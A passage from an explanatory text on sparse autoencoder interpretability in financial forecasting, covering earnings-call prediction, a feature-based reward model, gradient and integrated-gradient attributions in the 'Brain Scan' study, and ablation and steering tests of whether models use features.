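*SAE-FiRE* applies similar methods to earnings calls, in which company executives present results and answer analysts' questions. The data are 9,324 transcripts from 2012 to 2014, averaging about 8,500 words each. The task is to predict whether the next quarter's earnings per share will be above or below analysts' average forecast by at least half the standard deviation of those forecasts. The researchers drop the cases in between.

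They add up each SAE feature's activations over the whole transcript, up to 20,000 tokens, and rank the features by how well they separate good surprises from bad ones. One ranking uses an F-test on each feature, which compares the difference between the two groups with the variation within them. The other uses an ensemble of decision trees, which accounts for combinations of features. A logistic regression then makes the prediction from the top-ranked features.

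The regression reaches an accuracy of 80.1% and an AUC of 0.668, where 0.5 is chance, using 4,500 features from Gemma-2-9B selected by decision trees. High accuracy with a modest AUC suggests that one kind of surprise is much more common than the other, so the AUC is the better measure of performance.

The fair comparison with dense vectors is on the smaller Gemma-2-2B. Its SAE features give an AUC of 0.657, compared with 0.628 for a logistic regression on the model's last hidden state. Part of this gain probably comes from summing activations over the whole call, since the dense vector comes from the final token only. A neural network using all of the roughly 16,000 summed features, with no selection, achieved about half of the gain, with an AUC of 0.642.

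The most important features, with labels from Neuronpedia, differ between the two models. For the larger model they concern regulation, American inventions, conditional phrases and uncertainty, economic supply, and numerical values in science. For the smaller one they concern contracts and warranties, wealth, positive evaluations, urban environments, and politics. The researchers consider all of these relevant to corporate earnings, but this is a judgement of plausibility, and a generous one for features such as American inventions and urban environments.

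Some of these features may predict surprises for reasons that have little to do with their labels. A feature for scientific measurements could identify drug companies, whose earnings may be unusually hard to forecast. Adding up activations also makes a feature's total grow with the length of the call. If companies with bad news face longer questioning, any feature that is active throughout a transcript could help predict a negative surprise because its total reflects the call's length. Dividing each total by the number of tokens would rule out that explanation.

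### A score made of features

In the experiments above, the regression makes a forecast separate from the language model's. In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026) instead built a model, SARM, whose output is a weighted sum of SAE features. SARM is a reward model, which scores a chatbot's answers so that developers can train the chatbot to give answers people prefer.

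They cut a Llama 3 model off at a middle layer, discard everything above it and attach an SAE encoder. The score comes from the features active at the last token of the answer:

$$r = \sum_i w_i z_i$$

Here $z_i$ is the activation of feature $i$ and $w_i$ is its learned weight. Training adjusts the weights to give the higher score to the answer people preferred in each pair. It also adjusts the layers below the SAE but keeps the encoder fixed. GPT-4o labels the features after training, which is the right order because changes to the lower layers can alter what activates a feature.

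Each feature's contribution to the score is exact, as in the logistic regression. A feature labelled as calculations and programming has a weight of 0.00080, and one labelled as harmful actions and advice has −0.00088. The largest version scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, compared with 72.3 for GPT-4.1 and 71.8 for an ordinary reward model built on Llama.

Zhang and colleagues also selected a feature associated with safe answers and multiplied its weight by a constant. The scores of good answers to safety questions rose, while the distribution of other scores hardly changed. Part of this result follows from the arithmetic, because changing a weight cannot affect the score of an answer in which the feature is inactive. But the result also shows that the feature was active mainly in the answers that its label would suggest.

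As with Steerling-8B, exact contributions can still lack a known meaning. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the SAE encoder with a random layer of the same size, the reward model's score on RewardBench 2 fell only to 68.4. The rewards it assigns could be divided among its coordinates just as easily, but there would be little reason to expect those coordinates to have clear meanings. Even with the original SAE encoder, the examples for a feature labelled as ethical considerations include a standard polite closing that invites further questions, so the reward for "ethics" may partly be a reward for politeness.

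### The forecast that a fitted predictor explains

The concept ranking in the February Brain Scan depends as much on returns as on the language model. If Chen and colleagues fitted the regression to trading volume instead, using the same alerts and activations, the ranking could change even though the language model had not. Punctuation might become very important if earnings reports full of figures attract heavy trading, and Sentiment might matter much less because good and bad news can both lead people to trade.

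The reverse can also happen. Suppose someone altered the layers after the SAE so that the model answered N to every alert. Its answers would no longer depend on the news, but the activations at the SAE's layer would not change, and neither would the regression, its portfolio or the importance of any concept.

The regression and the language model also make different forecasts in practice. The November paper tests a portfolio based on Gemma's own answers about whether each alert is positive or negative for the company's shares. That portfolio has a Sharpe ratio of 4.24, compared with 5.22 for the regression on all labelled features.

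*SAE-FiRE* also suggests that information can be useful without the model relying on it. In Gemma-2-2B, features from layer 12 predict earnings surprises better than features from layer 20 (AUC 0.657 versus 0.635). The signal seems to become harder to extract as the network's representations shift toward predicting the next token.

A fitted predictor therefore shows which concepts in the activations help to forecast an outcome. That is what a fund needs to know if it trades on the regression, but someone who asks Gemma directly whether a share will rise needs to trace each concept's effects through the rest of the network.

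## Relative importance measured by gradients through the model

In the November 2026 version of their paper, Chen and colleagues explain Gemma's own forecasts using gradient-times-activation, which multiplies the forecast score's sensitivity to each feature by that feature's activation. The measure doesn't use share returns, so a concept cannot rank highly merely because it helps to predict the market.

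### From one token to a chart

Let $\ell_a$ be the forecast score for article $a$, the log-odds of P against N. The gradient for feature $j$ at token $s$ is the rate at which the score changes as the feature's activation $z_{jas}$ rises:

$$g_{jas} = \frac{\partial \ell_a}{\partial z_{jas}} = d_j \cdot \nabla_{x}\,\ell_a$$

Here $d_j$ is the feature's decoder direction, and $\nabla_x \ell_a$ contains the score's sensitivity to each coordinate of the residual stream at that token. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) gives the right-hand form, which follows from the chain rule. Backpropagation, which is also used to compute weight adjustments during training, computes all these sensitivities in one pass from the answer back to layer 20.

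With about 81 active features per token, a 500-token article has about 40,500 non-zero activations. Switching them off one at a time would take about 40,500 runs of the model, whereas the gradient method takes one forward pass and one backward pass.

A feature's contribution to the article's score is the product of activation and gradient, added up over tokens:

$$c_{ja} = \sum_{s} z_{jas}\, g_{jas}$$

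The earlier example with a three-coordinate residual stream used this calculation, with the multipliers 0.1, 0.1 and 2 as the gradient. The interest rates direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) has a sensitivity of 0.14, and multiplying it by an activation of 3.0 gives a contribution of 0.42. Because that network was linear, removing the feature would lower the score by exactly 0.42. In Gemma the product is only a first-order estimate, because it assumes that the slope at the feature's current activation stays the same all the way down to zero.

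Chen and colleagues then average each feature's contributions over the $n_t$ articles in month $t$ and combine the features of each topic $k$:

$$\bar{c}_{jt} = \frac{1}{n_t}\sum_{a=1}^{n_t} c_{ja}, \qquad C_{kt} = \sum_{j} w_{kj}\,\bar{c}_{jt}$$

The second sum covers only the features assigned to the topic. The weights $w_{kj}$ are proportional to the scores used to assign features to topics, and they sum to one within each topic. The last step is to take the absolute value of each topic's monthly score, sum these values within each of the five themes, average the sums over the months, and report each theme's share of the total.

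### Three forecasts from the same news

The table gives the shares that the paper reports for three of its fourteen forecasts. CAPEX is capital expenditure, the money companies spend on buildings and equipment.

| Forecast | Leading theme | Next themes | Largest topics, as shares of the leading theme |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAA corporate bond rate | Financial Markets & Instruments, 31% | Macro-Finance & Economics, 28% | Fixed Income 60% |
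| Real consumption | Macro-Finance & Economics, 34% | Corporate Finance 30%, Financial Markets & Instruments 25% | GDP 48%, Quantitative Easing 24% |
| Real nonresidential investment | Corporate Finance, 61% | | Investments 48%, CAPEX 21% |

Each topic's percentage is its share of a theme, so Fixed Income accounts for about 19% of the whole AAA chart (60% of 31%), and Investments for about 29% of the nonresidential investment chart.

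Gemma received the same article for all fourteen questions. Only the name of the variable changed, and that name comes after the article in the prompt. Each block uses only the current and earlier positions, so Gemma's activations over the article must be identical for every question.

This matters because the paper describes the sum over $s$ as covering the article's tokens. If the sum stops there, the three charts differ only because the gradients differ. The sum would also leave out any information that had reached later positions by layer 20, including the position where Gemma answers. If the sum instead covers the whole prompt, a feature that responds to the words "bond rate" in the question could raise the share of Fixed Income for every article, even those with no news about bonds.

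### Maps of activation are a different measure

The paper also includes maps that highlight parts of Gemma's "brain", with percentages beside them. The maps don't use gradients, so their percentages are not comparable with the shares above.

One example is a 2019 article about the bank BNY Mellon, which had lost a client for its exchange-traded fund business and was cutting about 200 jobs. When the question concerns the S&P 500, Passive Investing accounts for 12% of the mapped activation and Equity Markets for 7%. When it concerns employment, Human Resources accounts for 15% and Unemployment for 5%. Chen and colleagues draw the maps by subtracting each feature's average activation for that question over all 2019 articles, then subtracting the article's average over the fourteen questions, and setting negative results to zero.

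A feature can be bright on such a map without affecting the answer. A feature with an activation of 5 and a gradient of zero contributes nothing to the score, while one with an activation of 0.5 and a gradient of 2 contributes 1. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that activation alone does not identify a feature's effect.

The maps do have one advantage, because unlike the gradient shares, they subtract typical activation. This removes features that the wording of the question always activates.

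### What the percentages count

The shares in each chart sum to 100% only because the total leaves out the reconstruction error and every feature without a topic.

Some of the excluded features may shape forecasts without having a financial meaning. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) tested whether the tokens that a feature promotes form a coherent group, such as "freezer", "ice" and "chilled". Averaged over the layers of Gemma-2-9B, about 26% of features passed, though that figure depends on the thresholds they chose. They argue that features that fail the test can still have computational roles, such as changing which earlier tokens the next layer draws on. A feature that makes the model draw on a paragraph about the Federal Reserve could decide an interest rate forecast without belonging to any of the 46 topics.

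Marks and colleagues treat the reconstruction error as a separate component in their attributions. They found that removing the residual-stream errors severely disrupted a small model's ability to match verbs to their subjects. The error's contribution is its dot product with the gradient $\nabla_x \ell_a$, which the backward pass has already computed. Chen and colleagues could therefore add slices for the error and the unlabelled features to every chart with almost no extra computation.

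A topic's score is a weighted mean of its features' contributions, not their total, because the weights within a topic sum to one. Suppose one topic has a single feature that contributes 0.3, and another has 100 equally weighted features that contribute 0.1 each. The first topic adds 0.3 to the forecast score and has a topic score of 0.3, while the second adds 10 but has a topic score of 0.1. Averaging also brings back the problem of feature splitting. If a wider SAE split the single feature into three that contributed 0.1 each, the first topic's score would fall from 0.3 to 0.1, although Gemma had not changed.

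A theme's score, by contrast, is the sum of its topics' scores, so themes with more topics tend to score higher. Corporate Finance has 13 topics, Financial Markets and Macro-Finance have 9 each, Risk Management has 8 and Portfolio Management has 7. If all 46 topics had equal scores, Corporate Finance would have 28% of every chart, and Financial Markets and Macro-Finance would have 20% each. Corporate Finance's 30% in the consumption forecast is close to this equal-score figure, and its average score per topic is lower than that of Financial Markets. Its 61% in the investment forecast is more than double the equal-score figure, which is too high to be due to its number of topics alone.

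Positive and negative contributions can also cancel before Chen and colleagues take absolute values. In a month when half the articles report rate rises and half report rate cuts, a monetary policy feature might contribute +2 to the score of each rate rise and −2 to the score of each rate cut. Its monthly contribution would be zero, even though it may determine every one of those forecasts. A feature that adds 0.1 to every article's score, whatever the news, would have a monthly contribution of 0.1 and rank higher.

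Letting opposite effects cancel is defensible for explaining a month's average forecast, since they cancel in that average too, but it is a poor guide to how Gemma reads individual articles. The shares also don't distinguish contributions that change from month to month from constant ones, although only the changing ones can explain why the forecast moved. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) avoids cancellation by taking the absolute value at each token before summing. The drawback is that two tokens with equal and opposite effects on the same answer both count in full.

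### When the slope is zero

All of these choices come after the gradient calculation, which can itself go wrong. Suppose a forecast score depends on two features, one for rate cuts and one for bond-buying by the central bank, and cannot rise above 1:

$$\ell = \min(z_1 + z_2,\ 1)$$

If both activations are 1, their sum is 2 and the score is at its ceiling of 1. A slight change in either activation doesn't change the score, so both gradients are zero. The method therefore assigns both features a contribution of zero, even though the score would be 0 without them.

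Only removing both features exposes the mistake, because either one alone is enough to keep the score at 1.

The opposite error arises when a score is nonzero only if both features are active, as in $\ell = z_1 z_2$. When both activations are 1, each gradient is 1, so the contributions sum to 2 although the score is 1. The table compares these two cases with a simple sum. Its last column gives the results of integrated gradients, which corrects the totals.

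| Score at $z = (1, 1)$ | Gradient-times-activation, each | Loss from removing one | Loss from removing both | Integrated gradients, each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $z_1 + z_2$ | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| $\min(z_1 + z_2, 1)$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| $z_1 z_2$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

Language models contain steps that behave like the ceiling. Gemma's final step before the logits rescales the residual-stream vector to a standard length, so doubling the vector would not change the answer, and the slope along the vector is zero. If researchers applied gradient-times-activation to that final vector, the contributions of all its features, the SAE's constant and the reconstruction error would sum to zero, whether Gemma's forecast strongly favored an increase or a decrease. At layer 20 the cancellation is not exact, because later blocks add to the vector, but there is still no reason for the contributions to sum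 to the forecast score.

### Integrated gradients and completeness

Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan introduced integrated gradients in 2017. Their method averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline $z'$ to the actual activations $z$:

$$\text{IG}_j = (z_j - z'_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_j}\Big(z' + \alpha\,(z - z')\Big)\,d\alpha$$

In the example with the ceiling, the path runs from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Each gradient is 1 over the first half of the path, where the activations sum to less than 1, and zero over the second half. Each gradient therefore averages 0.5, so each feature receives half of the score.

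The results always satisfy

$$\sum_j \text{IG}_j = \ell(z) - \ell(z')$$

This property, called completeness, means that the contributions sum to the difference between the score at the actual activations and the score at the baseline. It holds because the terms inside the integral, added over all features, give the slope of the score along the path, and integrating that slope gives the total change in the score.

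Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions, but the way that sum is divided among features may not be informative. Integrated gradients gives each of two features 0.5 both when either one is enough and when both are necessary. A fund manager who wanted to know whether the forecast would hold if the rate cut were denied would need to tell those cases apart.

Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FaCT*, built completeness into an image classifier. Every layer multiplies its input by a matrix that depends on the input and adds no constant, so the score for a category is exactly the sum of the concepts' contributions, whichever layer the concepts come from. The later layers receive only the SAE's reconstruction, so there is no error term to explain. For one picture of a school bus, the colour yellow contributes 4.3% of the score. But removing yellow may not lower the score by exactly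 4.3%, because the matrices change when the concepts change.

For an existing language model, integrated gradients takes more computing time than a single gradient. Marks and colleagues approximate the integral with 10 points along the path and calculate a gradient at each. When the features lie in several layers, the computing time also grows with the depth of the network, because features in an earlier layer affect those in a later one. An attribution at layer 20 alone avoids that increase, so using 10 points would take roughly 10 times as long as a single gradient.

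Completeness can also be used to test whether there are enough points. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* accepts a result only if the contributions sum to within 1% of the actual change and at least 48 of the top 50 features stay the same when the number of points is doubled.

The researcher also has to choose a baseline, which determines what the contributions measure. One option is to set every feature to zero and leave the reconstruction error and the SAE's constant unchanged. If Gemma's score is 1.10 and the score at this baseline is −0.40, the contributions sum to 1.50, and the remaining −0.40 is not attributed to any feature. But no real article would produce such a vector, so Gemma may behave unusually along the path.

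Another baseline is the feature's average activation over many articles. Suppose a feature has an activation of 2 on every prompt because it responds to the instructions, and its gradient is a constant 0.5. It contributes 1 to every forecast when measured from zero, but nothing when measured from the average. The average is better for explaining why an article led to a higher forecast than usual. A third baseline is the feature's activation on a second text, such as the same story with the court's decision reversed. The contributions then explain the difference between the two forecasts.

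### How well gradients predict real interventions

Researchers can check a gradient estimate by making the change it describes. Much of the evidence concerns attribution patching, which estimates the effect of replacing an activation $a$ with its value $a'$ from another text. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that locate the parts of a network behind a behaviour, gives the estimate as

$$(a - a')\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

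where $m$ is the output of interest. With $a' = 0$, this is gradient-times-activation.

Early tests of gradient-based estimates gave mixed results. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared estimated and actual effects for connections between a network's components and found an $R^2$ of 0.27, so the estimates accounted for about a quarter of the variation in the actual effects. The estimates were typically about twice the true effects. For one outlying connection, the effect levelled off as the researchers moved its value towards the replacement, so the initial slope overstated the total effect.

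SAE features have given better results. Marks and colleagues compared estimates with actual effects in Pythia-70M, a very small language model, and found that attribution patching was generally accurate. It sometimes underestimated effects, mainly in the earliest layers, and integrated gradients improved those estimates considerably. In the larger Pythia-410M, *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.987 between the sizes of the estimated and actual effects across 303 ablations. The size of an estimate correlated much more weakly, at 0.354, with whether its sign was right.

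The most relevant evidence for the Brain Scan comes from *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, in which Guo, Li and Chen (2026) tested four language models on eleven tasks, including capital cities, antonyms and arithmetic. One of the models was Gemma-2-9B, with an SAE as wide as the one Chen and colleagues use. When switching off a single feature changed the output, the gradient estimate had the right sign in 93% of cases on Gemma-2-9B, and in 91% to 97% across the four models.

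In one example, Gemma completes the sentence "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Guo and colleagues ranked features by their statistical association with the answer. Switching off the top-ranked feature hardly changed the probability of "Turkish", but switching off the feature ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. The gradients closely predicted both results. The researchers chose this example after seeing the overall results, but the wider comparison agrees with it.

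Guo and colleagues fitted regressions that predicted the language model's output from the activation of a single feature. For the features with the largest coefficients, the coefficient was typically 130 to 400 times the effect of actually changing the feature, and it had the wrong sign for 21% to 50% of them, depending on the model. A regression can therefore badly misjudge a feature's influence even when it is fitted to the model's answers rather than to share returns.

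Gradient estimates become less reliable as the change in a feature's activation gets larger. For steps of a quarter of a standard deviation, the estimates matched the measured effects almost exactly. When the researchers moved a feature by its maximum observed activation, the estimate was off by more than half for 4% to 24% of the features they had selected by association, depending on the model. At five times the maximum, it was off by that much for 65% to 74%. The result at the maximum activation is the most relevant to attribution, which extends the slope from a feature's current activation to zero, a distance no larger than that maximum.

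The effect of switching off a group of features is harder to predict than the effect of switching off one. When Guo and colleagues switched off whole groups, interactions among the features caused most of the gradient method's error on Gemma-2-9B, though not on the other three models. The Brain Scan's charts compare whole groups of topics, so the method's accuracy on single features only partly supports them. The prompts also differ greatly, since a newspaper article is far longer than a question about a capital city.

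Newer methods are designed to improve the estimate with less computation than integrated gradients. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes relevance patching, a 2025 method that replaces the gradient with a signal whose total stays the same from one layer to the next. The method needs only one backward pass.

Gradients can also be inaccurate when researchers trace how features in one layer affect SAE features in another. The calculation treats the set of active features as fixed, but a small change can turn a feature on or off by pushing it past the SAE's cutoff. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) found that these switches accounted for most of the change in a TopK SAE's activations. The Brain Scan avoids this problem because there is no second SAE between layer 20 and the answer.

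*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, recommends treating large attribution scores as a shortlist to check by patching or ablation. Chen and colleagues publish no ablation check of their shares. They describe the contributions as first-order approximations. They also use this approximation to set steering strengths, and warn that the resulting probabilities may miss their targets.

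The lack of a check matters more when concepts have similar shares of a forecast. Financial Markets leads Macro-Finance by only three percentage points in the AAA forecast, so moderate errors in the gradients, or a different way of weighting features, could reverse the order. Corporate Finance has 61% of the investment forecast, so only a much larger error could move it out of first place.

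## Testing by intervention whether the model uses a concept

A gradient estimates how a forecast would change if a feature changed. An intervention changes the feature and reruns the model. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) distinguishes four conclusions, of very different strength, that the result can support. The table applies them to a feature for interest rate cuts.

| Claim | Meaning | Evidence |
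|---|---|---|
| Association | The feature is more active in news of rate cuts than in other news | Its activations separate the two kinds of news in new articles |
| Control | Editing the feature changes the forecast | Steering |
| Sufficiency | Giving the feature its rate-cut value in other news produces the rate-cut forecast | Copying values from rate-cut news into other news |
| Use | The forecast for rate-cut news depends on the feature | Taking the rate-cut value away, or restoring it after an earlier edit |

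Each claim requires more of the feature than the one before, and a feature can pass the test for use but fail the test for sufficiency. Researchers often show association and control, then write as if they had shown use.

### Changing one activation

To edit a feature, a researcher runs the model up to the SAE's layer, uses the encoder to find the feature's activation $a_j$, and chooses a new value $a^\ast$. The researcher then adds the difference to the residual stream along the feature's decoder direction $d_j$ and runs the remaining layers:

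$$r' = r + (a^\ast - a_j)\,d_j$$

Ablation sets $a^\ast$ to a reference value, like the baseline in integrated gradients. This value can be zero, an average or the feature's activation in another text. Suppose a monetary policy feature has an activation of 5 in an article about a rate cut, and each unit lowers the forecast score by 0.2. Setting the feature to zero raises the score by 1.0. If its average in financial news is 2, setting it to that average raises the score by 0.6. If its activation is 1 in a similar article about a bank merger, copying that value raises the score by 0.8.

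Zero is an unnatural value for a feature that is active on every prompt, and an average can be unnatural too. A feature with an activation of 0 in half of all articles and 4 in the other half averages 2, a value it never takes. A value copied from another article is one the feature does take, but the edited vector as a whole may still be one that no text would produce.

Steering adds a fixed amount $\alpha d_j$ regardless of the feature's current activation, so it is the edit most likely to push the feature outside the range of values it takes on ordinary text.

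The formula edits the original vector, so it keeps the part that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Some researchers instead replace the whole vector with the SAE's reconstruction, minus one feature. This can mislead, because losing the unreconstructed part can also change the forecasts. In *Dissecting Chronos*, Mishra (2026) tested features of Chronos-T5, a model that forecasts series of numbers. All 392 single-feature ablations made the forecasts worse, and Mishra concluded that every tested feature was causally relevant. At the last encoder layer, removing any one of 200 features raised the error score by about 2.37, and by 2.44 at most. Yet removing all 200 together changed the score from 3.59 to 3.58.

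Mishra probably compared each ablated reconstruction with the untouched model, so every result included the damage from the reconstruction itself. That would explain why 200 features seemed to matter equally one at a time but not at all together. In *TSAE*, Liu and Xie (2026) avoid this problem by comparing the full reconstruction with one that leaves out a feature. As a check, they also subtract the feature's contribution from the original vector. They say the result measures the forecast's sensitivity to a specified edit and does not estimate a causal effect.

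### Copying values between paired inputs

Che and Li work with pairs of inputs that produce different behaviour. In one experiment, they gave 400 pairs of questions to Llama 3.1 8B, each pair with one name known to the model and one unknown to it. The model declined to answer 299 of the questions about unknown names and 120 of those about known names, a natural gap of 179. They wanted to know whether a single direction at layer 15 accounted for this gap. They had computed the direction by subtracting the average vector for known names from the average for unknown names.

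They copied values along this direction in three ways:

- Installation copies the value from the unknown name into the question about the known name. Refusals to answer rose from 120 to 280, which is 160 of the 179, or 0.89 of the gap.
- Removal copies the value from the known name into the question about the unknown name. Refusals fell from 299 to 287, or 0.07 of the gap.
- Rescue begins with an edit at an earlier layer, which lowered refusals from 299 to 249. Restoring the direction's original value at layer 15 brought them back to 262, which reverses 13 of the 50 lost refusals, or 0.26.

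Installation tests whether a direction is sufficient for the behaviour, and removal and rescue test whether the model uses it. The direction in Llama is nearly sufficient, but removal and rescue give little sign that the model depends on it. The table shows how much the results varied.

| Representation | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 147 grammar features, Pythia-70M | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
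| Known–unknown direction, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Known–unknown direction, Gemma 2 2B | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Unknown-name feature, Gemma 2 2B | 0.12 | 0.07 | Not run |
| Known-name feature, Gemma 2 2B | 0.05 | 0.20 | Not run |

The grammar features come from Marks and colleagues, who linked them to matching verbs with subjects. Che and Li tested them on new nouns, using pairs such as "The nurse" and "The nurses", and measured the difference between the logits of the singular and plural verbs. The natural gap was 7.32. Random groups of features, matched for group size and how often they were active, changed the difference by only 0.28 to 0.65. The grammar features show that an SAE can find something a model uses, at least in a very small model performing a simple task.

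The method used to write a value into the model also affects the result. Adding $(a^\ast - a_j)\,d_j$ may not make the encoder return exactly $a^\ast$, because the encoder's weights for a feature differ from the feature's decoder direction. Che and Li therefore tried a second method for the grammar features, which searches for an edit that makes the encoder return the requested values almost exactly. It reproduced the behaviour less well, with installation at 0.80 and rescue at 0.56. The later layers take the residual stream as input, not the encoder's output, so an edit that brings the encoder closer to the requested values can still be less faithful to the model's computation.

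### When other components compensate

Removal can miss a feature that the model uses. If either of two features is enough to produce the forecast, removing one changes nothing, as in the earlier example of a score with a ceiling. Rescue can detect such a feature, because after an edit disables both, restoring one brings the forecast back. If the forecast needs both features, removing either one destroys it, but restoring only one does not bring it back. Che and Li therefore use the larger of the two fractions to measure use.

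A network can also compensate for the edit. Che and Li cite ablation studies in which later components made up for attention heads that researchers had disabled. Similar compensation could explain why removal had so little effect in Llama, so 0.07 may understate the direction's role.

Steering is less vulnerable to this problem, because adding a signal can work even if the network has many substitutes for it. But for the same reason, successful steering cannot show that the feature is necessary.

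The information may also be present at other positions or layers. Che and Li tested a direction that makes Gemma refuse instructions. Removing it at one layer and one token lowered refusals by 6 percentage points, while removing it at every layer and token lowered them by 45. A news article may refer to a rate cut in several sentences, so ablating the concept at one token would be a poor test of whether the model uses it.

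### When steering leaves the natural range

The two Gemma features in the table come from Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, who reported in 2025 that the features track whether the model recognizes a name. Che and Li confirmed the association on 800 new names, with an AUC of 0.874 for the known-name feature and 0.745 for the unknown-name feature. They also confirmed that the unknown-name feature affects whether Gemma answers, since steering with it at a strength of 400 raised the share of questions Gemma declined from 33% to 79%.

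They then set the same feature to chosen values, only at the last token of the name, in 400 new questions. Gemma declined 37.0% of them without any edit. Setting the feature to about 15.5, a high but natural value, gave 38.5%, a change well within sampling error. Setting it to 117.8, the value that the published steering reaches, gave 49.0%. The feature's highest natural value on these questions was 31.7, so Gemma responded clearly only to a value almost four times as high.

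The known-name feature failed a similar test. Gemma's accuracy was 11.2 percentage points higher over 500 pairs when a question used an entity's common name, such as "Battlefield Play4Free", instead of the rare alias "BFP4F". Copying the whole vector from the common-name question into the alias question raised accuracy by 10.6 points, but copying only the feature's value lowered it by 0.2 points. The information that improved accuracy was therefore in the vector at that layer but not in this feature.

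These tests do not rule out a role for the features. Che and Li had only 148 pairs for the Gemma features, and the 95% interval for installing the unknown-name feature runs from −0.10 to 0.34 of the natural gap. But the tests can detect effects, since setting the refusal direction to a natural value raised refusals by 29 points.

Steering strengths and activations are on different scales. In the experiment, adding one unit of the unknown-name feature's decoder direction raised the feature's raw value by only about 0.28, so a strength of 400 raised it by 113. A researcher who compared 400 directly with natural activations would overstate how far the steered value exceeded them.

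### Steering a positive-sentiment feature

In both 2026 versions of the Brain Scan, Chen and colleagues steer Gemma with feature 111712, which is labelled "positive sentiment", while it classifies company news as positive or negative. The table gives the share of the news that Gemma classifies as positive.

| Steering strength | February 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| −100 | 56.0% | 58.4% |
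| 0 | 64.5% | 67.6% |
| 100 | 77.2% | 77.4% |

The share rises steadily at the strengths in between, which is good evidence of control. It is not evidence of sufficiency or use, because Chen and colleagues neither report the feature's natural range nor ablate it. If one unit of steering raised this feature's raw value by 0.28, as in Che and Li's case, a strength of 100 would add 28. Whether that is extreme depends on how active the feature normally is in news alerts. Chen and colleagues also add the same amount at every token of the prompt, including words in the instructions where a sentiment feature might never be active.

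An SAE activation cannot be negative, so steering a feature below zero has no natural equivalent. If the feature has a raw value of 3 at some token, removing it subtracts an activation of 3, but steering at −100 pushes the vector much further in the same direction. The 58.4% figure therefore does not show how Gemma would classify the alerts without positive sentiment.

Downward steering also improved the portfolio based on Gemma's answers. In the November version, its Sharpe ratio rose from 4.24 to 4.51. The average return after alerts classified as positive rose from 0.95% to 1.05%, while the average after negative ones moved from −0.94% to −0.67%. Chen and colleagues think the steering corrected an optimism bias by making the model more selective in classifying news as positive.

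The returns fit that interpretation, but raising the cut-off without steering might produce returns just as good. Without steering, Gemma in effect outputs "positive" whenever it is the more likely of the two answers. A researcher could raise the required log-odds until only 58.4% of alerts qualified, then compare the resulting portfolio with the steered one. If they performed equally well, the gain would come from the stricter cut-off rather than from the feature's connection with sentiment.

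Chen and colleagues compare steering with changes to the prompt. When they instructed Gemma to be less optimistic, it classified at most 0.2% of alerts as positive. At the two extreme settings, the Sharpe ratio fell to 0.28 and 1.67. Steering clearly gives finer control here. That is useful for adjusting a model, but it does not show how the unadjusted model reaches its answers.

### Correcting the 2008 Treasury bill forecast

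In the November version, Chen and colleagues also correct Gemma's mistaken forecast of a sharp rise in the Treasury bill rate in 2008. They do this by steering, at a strength of 100, with a feature assigned to Quantitative Easing, the central bank bond-buying that began around that time.

This again shows control. Many other edits that lower the log-odds of an increase could also have corrected the forecast, and these might include edits to a feature for recessions or to a direction with no economic meaning. The correction therefore doesn't show that Gemma went wrong because it gave too little weight to bond-buying. It is also mild evidence against natural sufficiency, because whatever value the feature had in the 2008 news was not enough to produce the right forecast.

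A stronger test would record the feature's values on bond-buying news from a period when Gemma forecast the bill rate correctly, then copy them in when Gemma reads comparable 2008 articles. If the forecast changed direction, a weak response to bond-buying would credibly explain the error, but if it changed only at a strength of 100, that explanation would remain a guess.

### Steering risk aversion

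In the February version, Chen and colleagues ask Gemma to divide $100 between an S&P 500 fund and bonds. As they strengthen a financial-risk feature, the average allocation to shares over 100 repetitions falls. Steering towards attention to wealth raises it.

The November version makes Gemma choose one of two investments and measures the probability it gives to each. It sets the steering strength to reach a target probability. At a setting of 50%, the target is halfway between the starting probability and 1, so a probability of 0.40 should become 0.70. In log-odds, this is a move from −0.41 to 0.85, an increase of 1.26. If each unit of steering adds 0.02 to the log-odds, as estimated from the gradient, the required strength is 1.26/0.02, or 63.

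When the model is steered, its choices shift smoothly with the setting, whereas instructions to be more or less risk-averse produce sudden jumps. Part of this contrast comes from the design, because Chen and colleagues choose steering strengths that produce equal steps in probability and cannot calibrate instructions this way. But the jumps persist when the instructions ask for changes of 10% or less, and they also occur in GPT-5.5, a much larger model. Steering strengths calibrated on one prompt have nearly the same effect on two reworded versions, which the calibration does not guarantee.

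Chen and colleagues also report that instructions change the activations of features for other economic topics, a problem they call concept leakage. At layer 20, steering has an automatic advantage on this measure because it adds one direction and leaves the rest of the vector unchanged. Any side effects would appear in later layers. Their behavioural test is more convincing. Instructions to be risk-averse sometimes reversed decisions that risk aversion should not affect, while steering preserved those decisions.

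These results support using steering to simulate investors with different preferences, but they do not show that Gemma uses a risk-aversion feature when it chooses without steering. The word clouds that Chen and colleagues use to check their topic names also show only that the model's output can be controlled. The gradient shares come closer to testing use because they start from natural activations, but without ablations they remain estimates.

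### Models that forecast from numbers

Researchers have run ablations on a financial forecasting model, though it doesn't work with text. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Mamba's Selective Gate in Financial Markets*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) trained a six-layer Mamba network on about 21 years of daily market data to forecast the returns of large American companies over the next five days. They then trained SAEs on its layers and looked for features that track rising, falling and sideways markets.

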